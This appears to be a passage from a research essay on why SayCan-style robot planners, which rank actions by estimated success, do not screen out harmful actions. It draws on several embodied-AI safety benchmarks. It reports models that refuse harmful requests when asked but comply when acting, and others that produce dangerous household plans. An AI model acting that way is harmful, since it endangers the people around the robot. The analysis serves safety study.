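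Affordance scores help SayCan avoid many infeasible actions. When Ahn and colleagues removed the scores and let the language model choose alone, the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen fell from 84% to 67%. On the 11 instructions that depend on the robot's current state, it fell from 64% to 18%. Some of the extra mistakes would have been harmless, such as a gripper closing on air, but a robot that often tries impossible things in a kitchen will probably break more things than a robot that doesn't.

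Many failures still occur despite the score. In the real kitchen, SayCan planned correctly for 81% of instructions, but the robot completed only 60%. Ahn and colleagues say that the system can't easily react when a skill fails even though its value is high. The score for putting things down is fixed, so it can't prevent bad placements.

A more basic problem is that the score has no information about how bad a failure would be, just as it has none about the consequences of success. The acceptable chance of success depends on those consequences. Dropping an apple seven times in ten is a nuisance, so a score of 0.3 might be good enough to try. For carrying a pan of hot oil, even a score of 0.8 should rule out the attempt, because one in five would go wrong. If the language scores were equal, the planner would still rank the oil higher.

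### Counting unsafe successes and unsafe failures

How much harm a feasibility check prevents depends on how often robots cause damage when they succeed and when they fail. The best figures come from later robots that use vision-language-action models as end-to-end policies, without SayCan's list of skills, planner or affordance scores. These figures can show whether, and how often, robots do damage while succeeding or fail without doing any, but not how often SayCan's robot did damage.

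Fan and colleagues tested 24 policies on two existing sets of simulated tasks: LIBERO, in which an arm moves objects on a tabletop, and RoboCasa-365, in which a mobile robot works in a kitchen. They did not change the tasks or the success criteria. They recorded 22,500 runs and afterwards checked the recordings against eight safety rules. Three of the rules limit contact force. Others limit how far the robot pushes other objects, how much a held object tilts or slips, and the load on the robot's joints. The arm is also forbidden to touch itself. Each rule applies only to tasks where it makes sense. For instance, the tilt rule doesn't apply to putting a bottle in a wine rack, because the robot has to tilt the bottle.

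A high success rate doesn't guarantee a safe run. On the tabletop, 15 policies had success rates above 90% but broke at least one rule in 18% to 28% of their runs. In the kitchen, between 38% and 56% of each policy's successful runs broke a rule.

The results also support the argument about failed attempts. In the 18,000 runs where the policies faced matching starting conditions, 58% of the failures broke a rule, compared with 22% of the successes. Failed runs tend to be longer and so have more time for accidents, but this doesn't fully explain the difference. *SafeManip* (2026), a separate test of robot policies on the same two sets of tasks, counted violations per safety-relevant event and found a rate about 1.7 to 7 times as high in failed runs as in successful ones. Every policy still had violations in its successful runs, in 0.7% to 4.1% of such events.

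The averages that Fan and colleagues publish make it possible to work out roughly what a perfect feasibility check would achieve. Suppose it foresaw every failure and stopped the robot from making the attempt:

| Out of every 100 runs | Successful and safe | Successful but unsafe | Failed and safe | Failed and unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop (18 policies) | 75 | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| Kitchen (9 policies) | 30 | 25 | 20 | 26 |

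In the kitchen, the imaginary check would prevent 26 of 51 unsafe runs, but 25 of the remaining 55 runs would still be unsafe. On the tabletop, where the robots rarely fail, it would prevent only 4 of 22. A feasibility check thus prevents less harm as the robot becomes more reliable. Real checks would prevent fewer unsafe runs than this imaginary one because they mistake some infeasible tasks for feasible ones.

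The table also shows that the gap between 58% and 22% comes partly from the mix of tasks. In both settings, more than half of failed runs were unsafe. Among successful runs, the share was about 19% on the tabletop and 46% in the kitchen. Pooling the two settings exaggerates the difference between failed and successful runs, because most successes were easy tabletop runs. At the kitchen rates, raising a robot's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower its chance of breaking a rule only from about 52% to 47%, if nothing else changed.

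These percentages depend heavily on where the limits are set. Raising the force limit from 200 to 500 newtons cuts the average share of unsafe successes in the kitchen from 45.9% to 25.5%, and lowering it to 100 newtons raises the share to 71.1%. The simulator may also misjudge the force of brief impacts. On one kitchen task, moving an item from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a rule. The rule may be too strict for that task, or none of the policies may be able to do it gently. Fan and colleagues leave the question open. With all the main limits loosened (to 500 newtons of force and 5 cm of displacement, for example), 19% of successful kitchen runs were still unsafe, compared with 2.4% on the tabletop.

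They also ran a test on a real arm, which succeeded in 26 of 40 attempts to put packages in a box. In four of those successes, the package slipped or fell from the gripper too early but still landed in the box. The arm moved or knocked over another object in five runs, four of which were failures. The numbers are tiny, and one of the researchers labelled the runs from video, but unsafe successes and damaging failures both occurred outside the simulator.

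*MANIGUARD* (2026), another safety benchmark, points out that a robot can also look safe by doing nothing, so it counts runs separately if the robot never touches a relevant object. Fan and colleagues checked for the same effect and found it was small. In most of their tests, the robot touched something in every run.

Inactivity matters more in *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments*, a study of longer household chores. Rasouli, Wu and colleagues (2026) reran the two best policies from a 2025 competition based on BEHAVIOR-1K, a large set of simulated household tasks. The competition's score is the share of a task's sub-goals that are met at the end, such as "the mixer is in the cabinet" or "the cabinet is closed". The score doesn't depend on how the robot met them, so a robot loses no points for dropping the knife on the floor while preparing vegetables.

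Rasouli and colleagues changed the score so that a sub-goal counts only if the robot handled the object safely and, for things like mugs and bottles, left it upright. In one of their examples, a robot puts three appliances in a cabinet but drops the mixer on the way and fails to close the door. It earns 0.75 under the original score and 0.50 under the revised one, because the dropped mixer no longer counts.

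On 20 tasks chosen for moderate difficulty and contact with surrounding objects, the winning policy's average score fell from 0.256 to 0.239, and the runner-up's from 0.192 to 0.173. Each policy's two scores come from the same runs, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the drops. On the task of bringing water, which is close to what SayCan's robot did, the runner-up's score fell from 0.400 to 0.267.

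The average drops are small, but they understate the damage. Many runs stalled early because the robot couldn't grasp something or get into position, which left it few opportunities to break things. The revised score also can't fall when damage makes a sub-goal fail, because the robot has already lost the credit for that sub-goal. On the bacon-cooking task, the runner-up averaged 4.8 violations involving the objects it was supposed to handle, and its score was 0.057 with or without the safety adjustment. The winner met none of the sub-goals for cooking cabbage, yet it averaged 1.5 violations involving other objects, such as knocking the chopping board to the floor.

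Better robots will stall less often, and more of their rule violations may then occur in runs that a success label would mark as 1. In the kitchen results from Fan and colleagues, the least successful of five policies tested under the same conditions completed 43.1% of its runs, and the most successful completed 81.9%. Both broke a rule in about half of their runs, but the share of runs that completed the task and broke a rule was 20.0% for the least successful policy and 37.7% for the most successful.

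## What multiplying the two scores does to a harmful proposal

SayCan always multiplies the affordance score by the language score. This sometimes keeps a harmful skill from ranking first and sometimes puts one there. Ahn and colleagues measured how the combined score performs on a set of kitchen requests.

### The 101 kitchen requests

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in seven families, some of which they collected from online workers and people in a real office kitchen. Three raters judged each plan, and it counted as correct if two agreed that it could carry out the instruction. The table gives the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen, with the full product and with the language score alone.

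| Family of instructions | Number | Both scores | Language score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One skill ("Let go of the coke can") | 15 | 100% | 73% |
| Loosely named objects ("Bring me a fruit") | 15 | 67% | 53% |
| Loosely named actions ("Restock the rice chips on the far counter") | 15 | 100% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out ("Move the rice chips to the far counter") | 15 | 93% | 93% |
| Dependent on the robot's current state | 11 | 64% | 18% |
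| Collected from the public | 15 | 87% | 67% |
| Long tasks | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| All | 101 | 84% | 67% |

That is 85 correct plans against 68. Five of the 17 extra plans come from the 11 instructions that depend on the robot's state. The language model receives only text, so it has no information about whether the robot starts beside the user, at the table or with a can already in its gripper. Each family has so few instructions that a difference of one or two plans means little.

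Changing the language model had an effect of similar size. The share of correct plans fell from 84% to 70% when FLAN replaced PaLM, the larger Google model that SayCan normally used. On the state-dependent instructions the share stayed at 64%, which suggests that the affordance scores limited performance there. Ahn and colleagues also let PaLM write its own steps and matched each one to the most similar skill label, without any affordance score. This method produced correct plans 74% of the time, so affordances add 10 points over it and 17 over the language score alone.

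The language model caused 65% of the remaining errors. It often ended long tasks too early, for instance after bringing only one of two objects. It also had trouble with ambiguous references and with negation, as in "bring me a snack that isn't an apple". The affordance score can't correct a mistake about negation, because the score doesn't depend on the instruction. Many safety instructions are also negations, such as a request not to leave a knife on the table.

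None of the 101 instructions tests harm. The robot handled drinks, bags of chips, an apple, an energy bar and a sponge, and the only knife in the paper's instructions and examples is in the language model's prompt. The closest are requests such as "throw away all the items on the table", where some items might belong to someone else. The raters judged only whether the plan could achieve the request, so they would have counted a correct plan for a dangerous request as a success. The 17-point gain is good evidence that multiplying the scores removes steps that are impossible or out of order, but it isn't evidence about whether it removes dangerous ones.

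### Scissors for a toddler

The test has no dangerous request, so this example of the effect of multiplying the scores is hypothetical. Suppose someone asks the robot to bring a toddler the scissors, and the robot has a skill for picking them up. The language model gives "pick up the scissors" 0.6 and "go to the drawers" 0.2, both invented scores. The drawers are three metres away, so SayCan's distance rule gives "go to the drawers" an affordance score of 0.97.

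If the robot is bad at grasping scissors, "pick up the scissors" might have an affordance score of 0.2. Its combined score is then 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while going to the drawers scores 0.2 × 0.97 = 0.19, so the robot chooses the harmless step. If the robot then learns to grasp scissors reliably and the affordance score rises to 1.0, the combined score becomes 0.6, about three times the score for going to the drawers, and the robot chooses the harmful step. The danger to the child is at least as great in the second case.

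In general, a harmful skill h beats a harmless skill j when

a_h > a_j · (p_j / p_h)

where a is the affordance score and p the language score. Here the threshold is 0.97 × 0.2/0.6, or about 0.32. Under the formula for "pick up" skills, that corresponds to a raw value of about 0.30, on a scale where 0.2 counts as impossible and 0.5 as certain. The affordance score of the harmful skill enters the comparison only as a measure of the robot's competence, so any protection it gives disappears as the robot improves. In SayCan this would happen only if engineers retrained the value function to keep pace, because a separate policy moves the arm.

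A high language score for this kind of request is plausible. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) tests models that control a robot arm on instructions to put a harmful object within reach of a child or pet, and finds that they refuse when asked but comply when acting.

Even while the robot is clumsy, multiplying the scores may only delay the harmful step. Once the robot has gone to the drawers, SayCan doesn't let it choose that skill again. If the language score for the scissors stays at 0.6, their combined score is still 0.12, and the robot reaches for them unless another step scores higher. It will probably fumble the grasp. Only an affordance score of 0, which SayCan gives to raw values of 0.2 or less, would rule out picking up the scissors entirely.

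In the rest of the plan, travelling to the child scores close to 1 under the distance rule, and putting the scissors down scores exactly 1. Picking them up is therefore the only step where the affordance score could interfere, and once the robot is holding them, the score favours completing the plan.

### Why "done" rarely wins

A cautious planner would respond to the scissors request by doing nothing. The only option on SayCan's list that leaves the robot still is "done", which has a fixed affordance score of 0.1. A language score can't exceed 1, so the combined score of "done" can't exceed 0.1. If another skill has a combined score above 0.1, SayCan won't choose "done", however strongly the language model favours it.

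The handicap also applies when all the scores are low. Against a skill with an affordance score of 1, "done" wins only if the language model gives it more than ten times the probability. Suppose the model gives "done" 0.80 and "pick up the scissors" 0.10, and picking up the scissors has an affordance score of 1. The combined scores are 0.08 and 0.10, so the robot picks up the scissors even though the language model rated "done" eight times as likely.

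The low score for "done" is meant to end a plan when no feasible skill remains, and it is high enough to do so because the other skills then score close to 0. The low score also helps with long tasks, where the language model tends to stop early. In one run that Ahn and colleagues describe, the language model might have ended the task after the robot delivered the first of two sodas, but the affordance scores kept the robot going until it had brought the second.

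This makes the constant hard to adjust. If it were raised to 0.5, the language model could stop the robot by favoring that option just over two to one. That would help with the scissors, but the robot would also abandon more errands halfway, because SayCan uses the same word and the same number for "the task is finished" and "this should not be attempted".

### Cola in place of water

The product can also promote a skill that the language model considered a poor choice. Suppose a user asks for water. The robot has found the bottle, but other bottles stand so close to it that the gripper can't get around it. There is a can of cola in the open beside them. With invented language scores, the next round might look like this:

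| Skill label | Language score | Affordance score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the water | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| pick up the cola | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The cola's language score is one-sixteenth of the water's, but the robot picks up the cola because multiplying by the affordance scores eliminates the water. The cola's share of the total rises from about 6% to 96%, although what the user wants hasn't changed. "Done" would need a language score above 0.5 to win.

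Sometimes the user wants the planner to switch to a more feasible skill. If the request is "bring me a soda" and the coke is out of reach, it is sensible to bring a pepsi. But the product of the two scores doesn't separate acceptable substitutes from unacceptable ones. The language score reflects the difference to some extent, but the planner uses that score only to compare skills. A skill doesn't need a minimum score before the robot carries it out, except that it must beat the very low score for "done".

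An unwanted drink is usually just an annoyance, but one of the drinks in SayCan's kitchen was a grapefruit soda, and grapefruit interferes with some medicines. If the user wanted water to take tablets with, bringing the soda instead could be harmful. The affordance scores would make this mistake more likely because the soda is easy to pick up.

### Choosing the highest estimate

The worked cases assume that the affordance scores are correct. In practice the scores contain errors, and choosing the highest-scoring skill or movement favours those that the value function overestimates. The robot never tries the skills that the function underestimates.

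*Grounded in Contact* (2026) gives a small example with a real robot, whose planner chose movements using models trained to predict what each movement would do to an object. A model that predicted a single outcome for each movement predicted success on 12 of the 15 picks the planner chose, and 7 succeeded. With models that predicted a range of possible outcomes, picks succeeded about twice as often. That planner was choosing among ways of doing one skill, whereas SayCan chooses among skills, but any choice of the highest estimate tends to favor overestimates.

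In the example of the toddler and the scissors, the robot's clumsiness protects the child only if the estimate is accurate. The true chance of a successful grasp might be 0.2, but an estimate of 0.33 is enough to give the harmful step the highest combined score.

### Adding a score for progress

Later planners add more terms to the product. *SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2024) multiplies three scores. "Say" is the language model's probability for an action. "Can" is a classifier's estimate of whether the conditions for the action hold, so unlike SayCan's value functions it doesn't predict how well a robot would carry out the action. "Pay" estimates how much the action contributes to reaching the goal.

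They trained the last two models on examples of good plans from a reliable planning program. To train "Pay", they gave the last action of each plan a reward of 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on, where δ is a number between 0 and 1 (0.6 in their worked example). Actions from other plans received 0. An action therefore scores well if it comes near the end of a plan that reaches the goal.

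Hazra and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated robot that has to fetch a box from behind a locked door blocked by a ball. The robot could start by picking up the key or by moving the ball, so the two actions have about equal "Can" scores. With only "Say" and "Can", the robot picks up the key, puts it down to move the ball, and picks it up again, and the plan takes nine steps. Adding "Pay" gives moving the ball first a higher score, which shortens the plan to seven steps.

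Adding "Pay" raised the number of successful plans by two to seven on each of four sets of 100 simulated tasks, with the language model Vicuna choosing one action at a time. The number of successful plans that were also as short as the reference plan rose by one to eight. Hazra and colleagues set out to improve these two counts, neither of which measures damage.

SayCanPay suggests that "Pay", its estimate of progress toward the goal, could help a robot avoid some kinds of damage. Breaking an egg or letting a phone's battery run out may make the goal impossible to reach, so "Pay" could steer the planner away from such steps. The paper offers this as a possible reason for the small rise in successful plans but does not test it separately. Any such protection also depends on the goal, since a smashed egg on the floor lowers the robot's chance of finishing an omelette but makes no difference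 to "Pay" if the robot is fetching flour.

In the scissors case, the robot's low chance of grasping the scissors no longer keeps the harmful step from winning once the extra score is included. Suppose the "Pay" score is 0.6 for picking up the scissors, because that leads to the goal of delivering them, and 0.1 for going to the drawers. With the affordance score for the scissors still at 0.2, the harmful step scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.072 and the harmless one 0.2 × 0.97 × 0.1 = 0.019.

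"Pay" also penalises precautions that take extra steps. With δ at 0.6, the first action of a plan gets 0.36 times the payoff it would get if the plan were two steps shorter. Putting a knife away in a drawer takes more steps than leaving it on the table, so the language model's score for putting it away has to be high enough to offset the difference. A designer could counter this through the choice of training examples. If every example put knives in drawers, "Pay" would learn to rate those actions highly.

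The tests on unfamiliar scenes are more worrying, because multiplying in the other scores made the plans worse. When the language model Flan-T5 chose one action at a time on a task of putting blocks in bowls, the language score alone produced 94 successful plans out of 100. The number fell to 26 when Hazra and colleagues multiplied in the "Can" score, and to 18 when they multiplied in "Pay" as well. They suspect that the trained "Can" and "Pay" models had not generalised beyond their training data. Multiplying the scores could likewise lead a robot to choose a dangerous action that the language model had correctly given a low score.

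### Scoring a whole plan

SayCan chooses one step at a time, so it can choose a step that succeeds but makes a later one impossible. Lin, Agia and colleagues address this in *Text2Motion* (2023). In their example, the robot has to get a block onto a rack, but the block is out of reach. It must pick up a hook, pull the block closer, pick up the block and place it. Many grips on the hook would count as a successful pick, but only some let the robot pull with it.

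Their planner predicts the state after each skill and multiplies the estimated chances of success along the whole sequence:

P(plan succeeds) ≈ Q₁ · Q₂ · … · Q_H

Q₁ is the estimated chance that the first skill succeeds, and H is the number of skills. The planner adjusts details such as where to grip the hook to maximize the product of the skills' estimated chances of success, then combines the result with the language model's probability for the sequence. The method solved 82% of a set of tabletop tasks, compared with 13% for earlier planners like SayCan. The test tasks were chosen to include dependencies between steps, so the gap would be smaller on simple errands.

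Each Q still comes from a success label of 1 or 0 for the skill, so the longer product adds no information about harm. It can also give a dangerous plan the higher score. Suppose the robot has to put down a knife, and every skill succeeds nine times in ten. Leaving the knife on the table takes two skills, picking it up and putting it down, for a product of 0.81. Putting it in a drawer takes four, since the robot also has to open and close the drawer, for a product of 0.66. The language model's score for the drawer plan has to be about a quarter higher to make the two plans equal. SayCan doesn't have this particular bias, because it never multiplies across steps.

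Looking ahead does have one clear advantage for safety. Lin and colleagues point out that SayCan never produces a complete plan before it starts to move, so no one can check beforehand whether the plan meets safety criteria. Text2Motion predicts a sequence of states that can be checked first.

A plan can have a high combined score and still not do what the user asked. If there are two dishes on the table and the user wants all of them in the sink, the language model may rate a plan that moves only one as likely, and that plan may be easy to carry out. One way to check for success is to ask the language model to turn the instruction into a list of conditions, such as "the red block is on the rack", and accept a plan only if some predicted state meets them. A plan that meets the conditions passes, whatever else it changes along the way.

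A high product couldn't guarantee that the plan moved all the dishes, so Lin and colleagues added a separate yes-or-no test instead of another factor. The case for a separate test seems at least as strong for harm. A plan that leaves scissors with a toddler can score high on every factor in the product, and it would also meet its goal conditions.

### Planners that rank by success in 2025 and 2026

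Robot planners still commonly choose actions by their estimated chance of success, though a wider range of models now produces the estimate. In his 2026 dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Christopher Agia, who worked on Text2Motion, defines the problem of coordinating skills as estimating and maximising the chance that the whole sequence succeeds.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, replace the list of skills with pictures of intermediate goals. They select frames from robot videos by how easily the robot could get from one frame to the next and how much progress each frame shows, then train a video model to produce such frames as a plan. They say this echoes SayCan's split between affordance and relevance to the task. The system completed 91.2% of a set of long simulated tasks.

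Gao and colleagues' first measure falls by 5% for each time step the robot needs. A goal the robot is certain to reach in ten steps scores about 0.60, roughly the same as a goal one step away that it reaches 63% of the time. They note that the measure combines speed with reliability, so slow, careful movement lowers the score, as it does with other discounted values.

*V-VLAPS* (Ren, Salamatian and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to smaller choices. It uses a value estimate, trained on recordings of a robot policy's attempts, to guide a search through possible movements. With the normal amount of search, the estimate made no overall difference. With more search, it raised the success rate by 6 percentage points on one set of simulated tasks and 4 on another. In many of the hard failures, the values of the competing options were too close together to help much.

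Other systems get the estimate by prompting a general-purpose model. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026), the planner's prompt requests a probability of success given the available skills and the scene, with an instruction not to default to 0.8. In *CycleVLA* (2026), a vision-language model uses camera images to predict, when the robot is about 90% of the way through a subtask, whether the subtask will succeed. Its instructions are to continue by default if success looks reasonably likely, and to back up only on strong visual evidence that the subtask will fail.

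The factory system in *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts some damage as failure. It uses two robot arms to build LEGO models and updates each skill's estimated chance of success from records of earlier runs. The failures in those records include collisions and collapsed structures as well as missed grasps, so a skill that often causes collisions would score lower. SayCan's simulated reward did not ensure this. The estimate still doesn't show which kind of failure to expect.

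Yu and colleagues also suggest that the planner could use the estimate for more than ranking, by adding an extra camera check before the steps most likely to fail or swapping a worn brick for a better one. They currently make these changes by hand, and their automatic planner ranks sequences by how long they take in simulation.

Some newer planners can also reject every option and try again. In *Verify2Act* (2026), a vision-language model proposes three plans, and a second model predicts their results before the robot moves. A plan must pass fixed thresholds, and the system can ask for new plans up to twice. This removes one weakness of SayCan, which executes the best option on its list even if every option is bad. The researchers tested the system on a small arm moving coloured blocks and measured whether the plan was correct and whether the robot completed it. For preventing harm, it matters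 a great deal what a planner's thresholds apply to. *ConceptBot* (2025) still multiplies the two scores as SayCan does, but it lowers the affordance score of fragile or dangerous objects, so the score no longer measures feasibility alone.

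## What the language model and the fixed list of skills can screen out

The affordance score carries little information about harm, but the list of skills and the language model also affect what a SayCan robot does. Researchers choose the skills beforehand, and the language model ranks them for each request. Either the list or the ranking could keep the robot from taking a harmful action. Google's public statements about SayCan's safety rely mainly on the list.

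### Google's case for a fixed list

Ichter and Hausman name safety as one benefit of having the language model score options instead of writing its own reply, because the model can then return only "pre-selected responses". They describe GPT-3's vacuum-cleaner suggestion as possibly unsafe as well as impossible. SayCan can't pass that suggestion to the robot, because vacuuming isn't on its list of skills.

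Google Research makes a stronger claim on its SayCan demonstration page, that the system is "constrained to commands that are safe for a robot to perform". It doesn't explain how the commands were judged to be safe. The sentence appears next to the user's request, so "commands" could mean the skills or the requests that visitors can choose from. The eight requests all involve drinks, snacks or a spilled orange soda.

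SayCan's fixed list of skills covers finding and going to things, moving them around, and opening and closing drawers, so the robot can't light a burner, pour bleach or slice anything. This protection doesn't depend on the language model's judgement, so it holds even for requests that nobody anticipated. It is incomplete, though, because some of the skills knock objects over, which makes a mess if the object is an open can.

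Google Research also lists protections in the robot itself, including hardware safety layers, an emergency stop and "move-to-contact" behaviours. The last are presumably motions like SayCan's scripted placing, in which the arm moves until it touches a surface. These protections can soften a collision or let a bystander halt the robot, but they don't affect which skill it chooses. A robot that gently set a knife down on a chair would probably not trigger any automatic protection.

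Ichter and Hausman also believe that SayCan's interpretability allows safe interaction with people, since a user can inspect the language score and the affordance score separately. This could help someone who is watching closely and can stop the robot in time. But a dangerous step gets two high scores if it fits the request and is easy for the robot, so the user can't rely on either score as a warning.

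### Harmless skills in the wrong place

Whether putting something down does harm depends on the object and the place, but anyone checking the list one skill at a time would probably approve "put down the sponge". *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household hazards, defines 41 causes of harm and links each to an action and the objects involved. Placing something accounts for 19 of the 41, more than any other action. Examples include a knife on a seat, metal in a microwave, a cloth on a hot stove and a full cup on a laptop. Switching things on accounts for another 11. Picking something up accounts for only one, taking food out of the garbage to serve it.

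These counts reflect what the researchers chose to include, not how often each accident happens. Still, a designer who removed every dangerous-sounding verb from a robot's list would leave many of these hazards in place, because they can arise from putting things down, and a robot that can't do that is of little use.

SayCan's labels hide the problem further, because "put down the orange soda" doesn't mention a location. In Google Research's demonstration, the robot throws away a soda by going to the trash and putting it down, and serves a replacement by bringing it to the user and putting it down. The final label and its affordance score of 1.0 are the same in both plans. If the discarded soda belongs to a colleague who hasn't finished it, the harm comes from combining two skills that are harmless on their own.

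A person could review all 551 skills in an afternoon or two, but the skills form about 304,000 ordered pairs. Most pairs are obviously fine or make no sense. Others can be safe in one room and dangerous in another. For example, putting a knife on a table is more dangerous if a child can reach it. Finding these pairs requires information about the room, which a list of skills doesn't include.

A short list of skills can also leave out the safe option. In the knife example from Zhang and colleagues, the safe plan needs the drawer skills, which Ahn and colleagues excluded from their main tests. Without those skills, the robot could still carry the knife to a counter the child can't reach, if the kitchen has one. Zhang and colleagues found that the safe plan in their tasks typically takes one more action than the unsafe one, and that avoiding physical danger often requires a sensor check, such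 as testing whether something is hot. SayCan's skill families don't include such checks.

### No words for a refusal

Asked to bring a toddler the scissors, a chatbot could write that this is a bad idea. SayCan's language model may be just as likely to produce that sentence, but SayCan never asks it for a sentence. It asks only how probable each listed label is, and whatever probability the model gives to other replies has no effect. With invented numbers:

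| Possible continuation | Probability | Affordance score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sentence explaining that scissors aren't safe for a toddler | 0.90 | not on the list | none |
| pick up the scissors | 0.020 | 1.0 | 0.020 |
| done | 0.010 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| go to the drawers | 0.005 | 0.97 | 0.005 |

Even if the language model gives a refusal by far the highest probability, the robot picks up the scissors because the list of skills doesn't include a refusal. The closest option is "done", which is rarely chosen because its affordance score is fixed at a low value.

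Engineers could add a label such as "decline the request", but they would have to choose its affordance score. The model's 0.90 is spread over many ways of wording a refusal, so the exact label might get only 0.05. If engineers set the affordance score to 1.0, because a robot can always decline, the combined score would be 0.05 and the robot would decline. If they treated the label like "done" and gave it 0.1, the combined score would be 0.005 and the robot would fetch the scissors. They would probably also need to add refusals to the worked examples in the prompt, since the model's answers follow the form of those examples.

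In the version of SayCan that Google Research demonstrated, the model writes a short interpretation of the request before scoring the skills, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. For a user who dislikes caffeinated soda, it wrote that the user wanted a drink without caffeine and that it would bring the water bottle. In the scissors case, the interpretation might mention the danger, and the label scores might change as a result. But the robot would still carry out the highest-scoring skill, and Google Research doesn't describe any mechanism that stops the robot if the interpretation contains an objection.

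### Orders that a model should refuse

A refusal label would help only if the language model tended to score it highly, and tests from 2024 and 2025 suggest that models often would not. SafeAgentBench, which Yin, Pang and colleagues released in 2024, contains 750 tasks in ten categories of hazard. According to Zhang and colleagues, even the best system tested on it rejected only 10% of the detailed hazardous tasks. The scenes were also simple, with an average of about four objects and three steps per task, according to Farag and colleagues.

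*SafeMind* (2025) has 1,405 pairs of instructions, each pairing a dangerous instruction with a safe one for the same picture. One of the dangerous instructions is to pour hot water near a dog, which the model should refuse. Seven general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, responded safely to 5% to 12% of the dangerous instructions. They completed 62% to 93% of the safe ones, so the low figures don't come from a general inability to follow instructions.

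GPT-4 judged the responses, and a different judge might have given somewhat different figures, but the gap is too wide for that to explain it. The models are also old, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even so, a model may identify an action as dangerous and still carry it out. In the robot-arm tests described earlier, the models refused when asked but complied when acting, and SayCan's scoring method only queries the model about what to do next.

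### Dangerous plans for reasonable requests

Most household accidents don't begin with a dangerous request. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, DESPITE, from tasks like the one with the knife, where the user's request is reasonable but some ways of carrying it out are dangerous. Its 12,279 tasks draw on existing collections of robot chores, a database of social norms and US hospital records of injuries involving consumer products. A language model turned this material into 33,728 draft planning problems, and automatic checks and human reviewers rejected nearly two-thirds of them.

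Each task has two versions. The planner being tested receives only the first, which lists the available actions, the goal and the relevant facts, such as a child being near the table. The second adds the rule that makes an action dangerous. A program runs the plan against both versions to check whether it works and whether it triggers the danger. The same plan always gets the same verdict, which isn't guaranteed when a language model is the judge.

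The verdicts are only as reliable as the rules, however, and some of the rules are evidently open to argument, even though at least one person reviewed every task. In one task, a robot has to clean a television. The rules count pouring the cleaning solution onto a rag as dangerous, because the rag may drip on the screen, and spraying the screen directly as safe, which is the opposite of common advice for cleaning screens.

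On the 1,044 hardest tasks, Zhang and colleagues give the share of dangerous plans for Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, the best planner, as 28.3% in their abstract and 28.7% in the main text. The table shows how widely models with similar planning ability differed in safety:

| Model | Plans that worked | Safe share of the working plans | Plans that avoided danger, working or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
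| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 99.5% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (thinking) | 99.3% | 56.7% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52.5% | 41.2% | 52.0% |

Model size improved planning much more than safety. Among the 18 open-source models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a rise of 26.8 percentage points in plans that worked, but only 4.5 points in plans that avoided danger. Between the Llama models with 3 billion and 405 billion parameters, the share of plans that worked rose from 0.5% to 52.5%, while the share that avoided danger rose from 41.4% to 52.0%.

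The 41.4% looks suspicious for a model that can hardly plan at all. To measure danger in plans that don't work, Zhang and colleagues alter the situation before each step so that the step becomes possible, and they skip any action that doesn't exist. A small model that writes irrelevant or invented steps can therefore avoid the danger by accident. If this happened, awareness of danger improves with size by somewhat more than the measured 4.5 points. Accidental avoidance can't explain the results at the top of the table, where nearly every plan worked and the share that avoided danger still ranged from about half to four-fifths.

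Three proprietary models that reason at length before answering, GPT-5, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, avoided danger in 71% to 81% of their plans, far more often than the other models. Reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because turning it on in DeepSeek's model raised the share of working plans by 47.8 points but left danger avoidance within the range of the other open-source models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training explains it, but the companies publish too little about their training to confirm this.

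The models had the most trouble with dangers that aren't physical. GPT-5 produced a safe, working plan for 86.9% of the tasks with physical dangers but for only 63.5% of those involving matters such as privacy or social norms. In one example, a delivery robot interrupts a church service instead of waiting. For a robot that carries soda cans around an office, violations like these are probably more common than injuries.

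The 1,044 tasks are the ones that a panel of seven models found hardest, and every task contains a hidden danger, so the rates don't measure the chance of an accident in an ordinary kitchen. Even on samples from the easier tasks, two large models outside the main test, Kimi-K2 and Mistral-Large, produced safe, working plans only 60% and 64% of the time.

### Two different products

Zhang and colleagues found that the share of tasks a model completes safely is close to the product of two rates:

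S ≈ F × SI

F is the share of plans that work, and SI, or safety intention, is the share that avoid danger whether or not they work. For GPT-5, F × SI is 0.995 × 0.814, or 81.0%, which equals the observed rate, S. Across all 23 models, a linear fit on F × SI explains 99% of the variation in S.

The approximation is less accurate for mediocre planners. For Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion parameters, the two rates multiply to 0.532 × 0.472, or 25%, but it completed only 16.8% of the tasks safely. Multiplying the rates would be exact if a plan's chance of working didn't depend on whether it avoids danger. It does, probably because the safe plan is usually longer, so a weak planner is more likely to get the short, dangerous plan right.

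SayCan also multiplies two numbers, a language score and an affordance score. The affordance score resembles F, although it applies to one robot in one state rather than a whole written plan. Neither score corresponds to SI. The language score measures how well a skill's label continues the text, so it combines the label's relevance to the request, its wording and any effect of danger on the model's prediction. A dangerous step that follows directly from the request can therefore score higher than a cautious one, and nobody can tell from the score how much the danger lowered it.

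The results also allow a rough test of what SayCan's approach could achieve with a perfect affordance score, one that rejected every plan that didn't work. It would reject nearly half of Llama-3.1-405B's plans, and 59% of the rest would be dangerous. It would reject almost none of Gemini-3-Pro-Preview's plans, and about 28% of the rest would be dangerous. As language models improve, most of the remaining failures are ones that a feasibility check can't detect.

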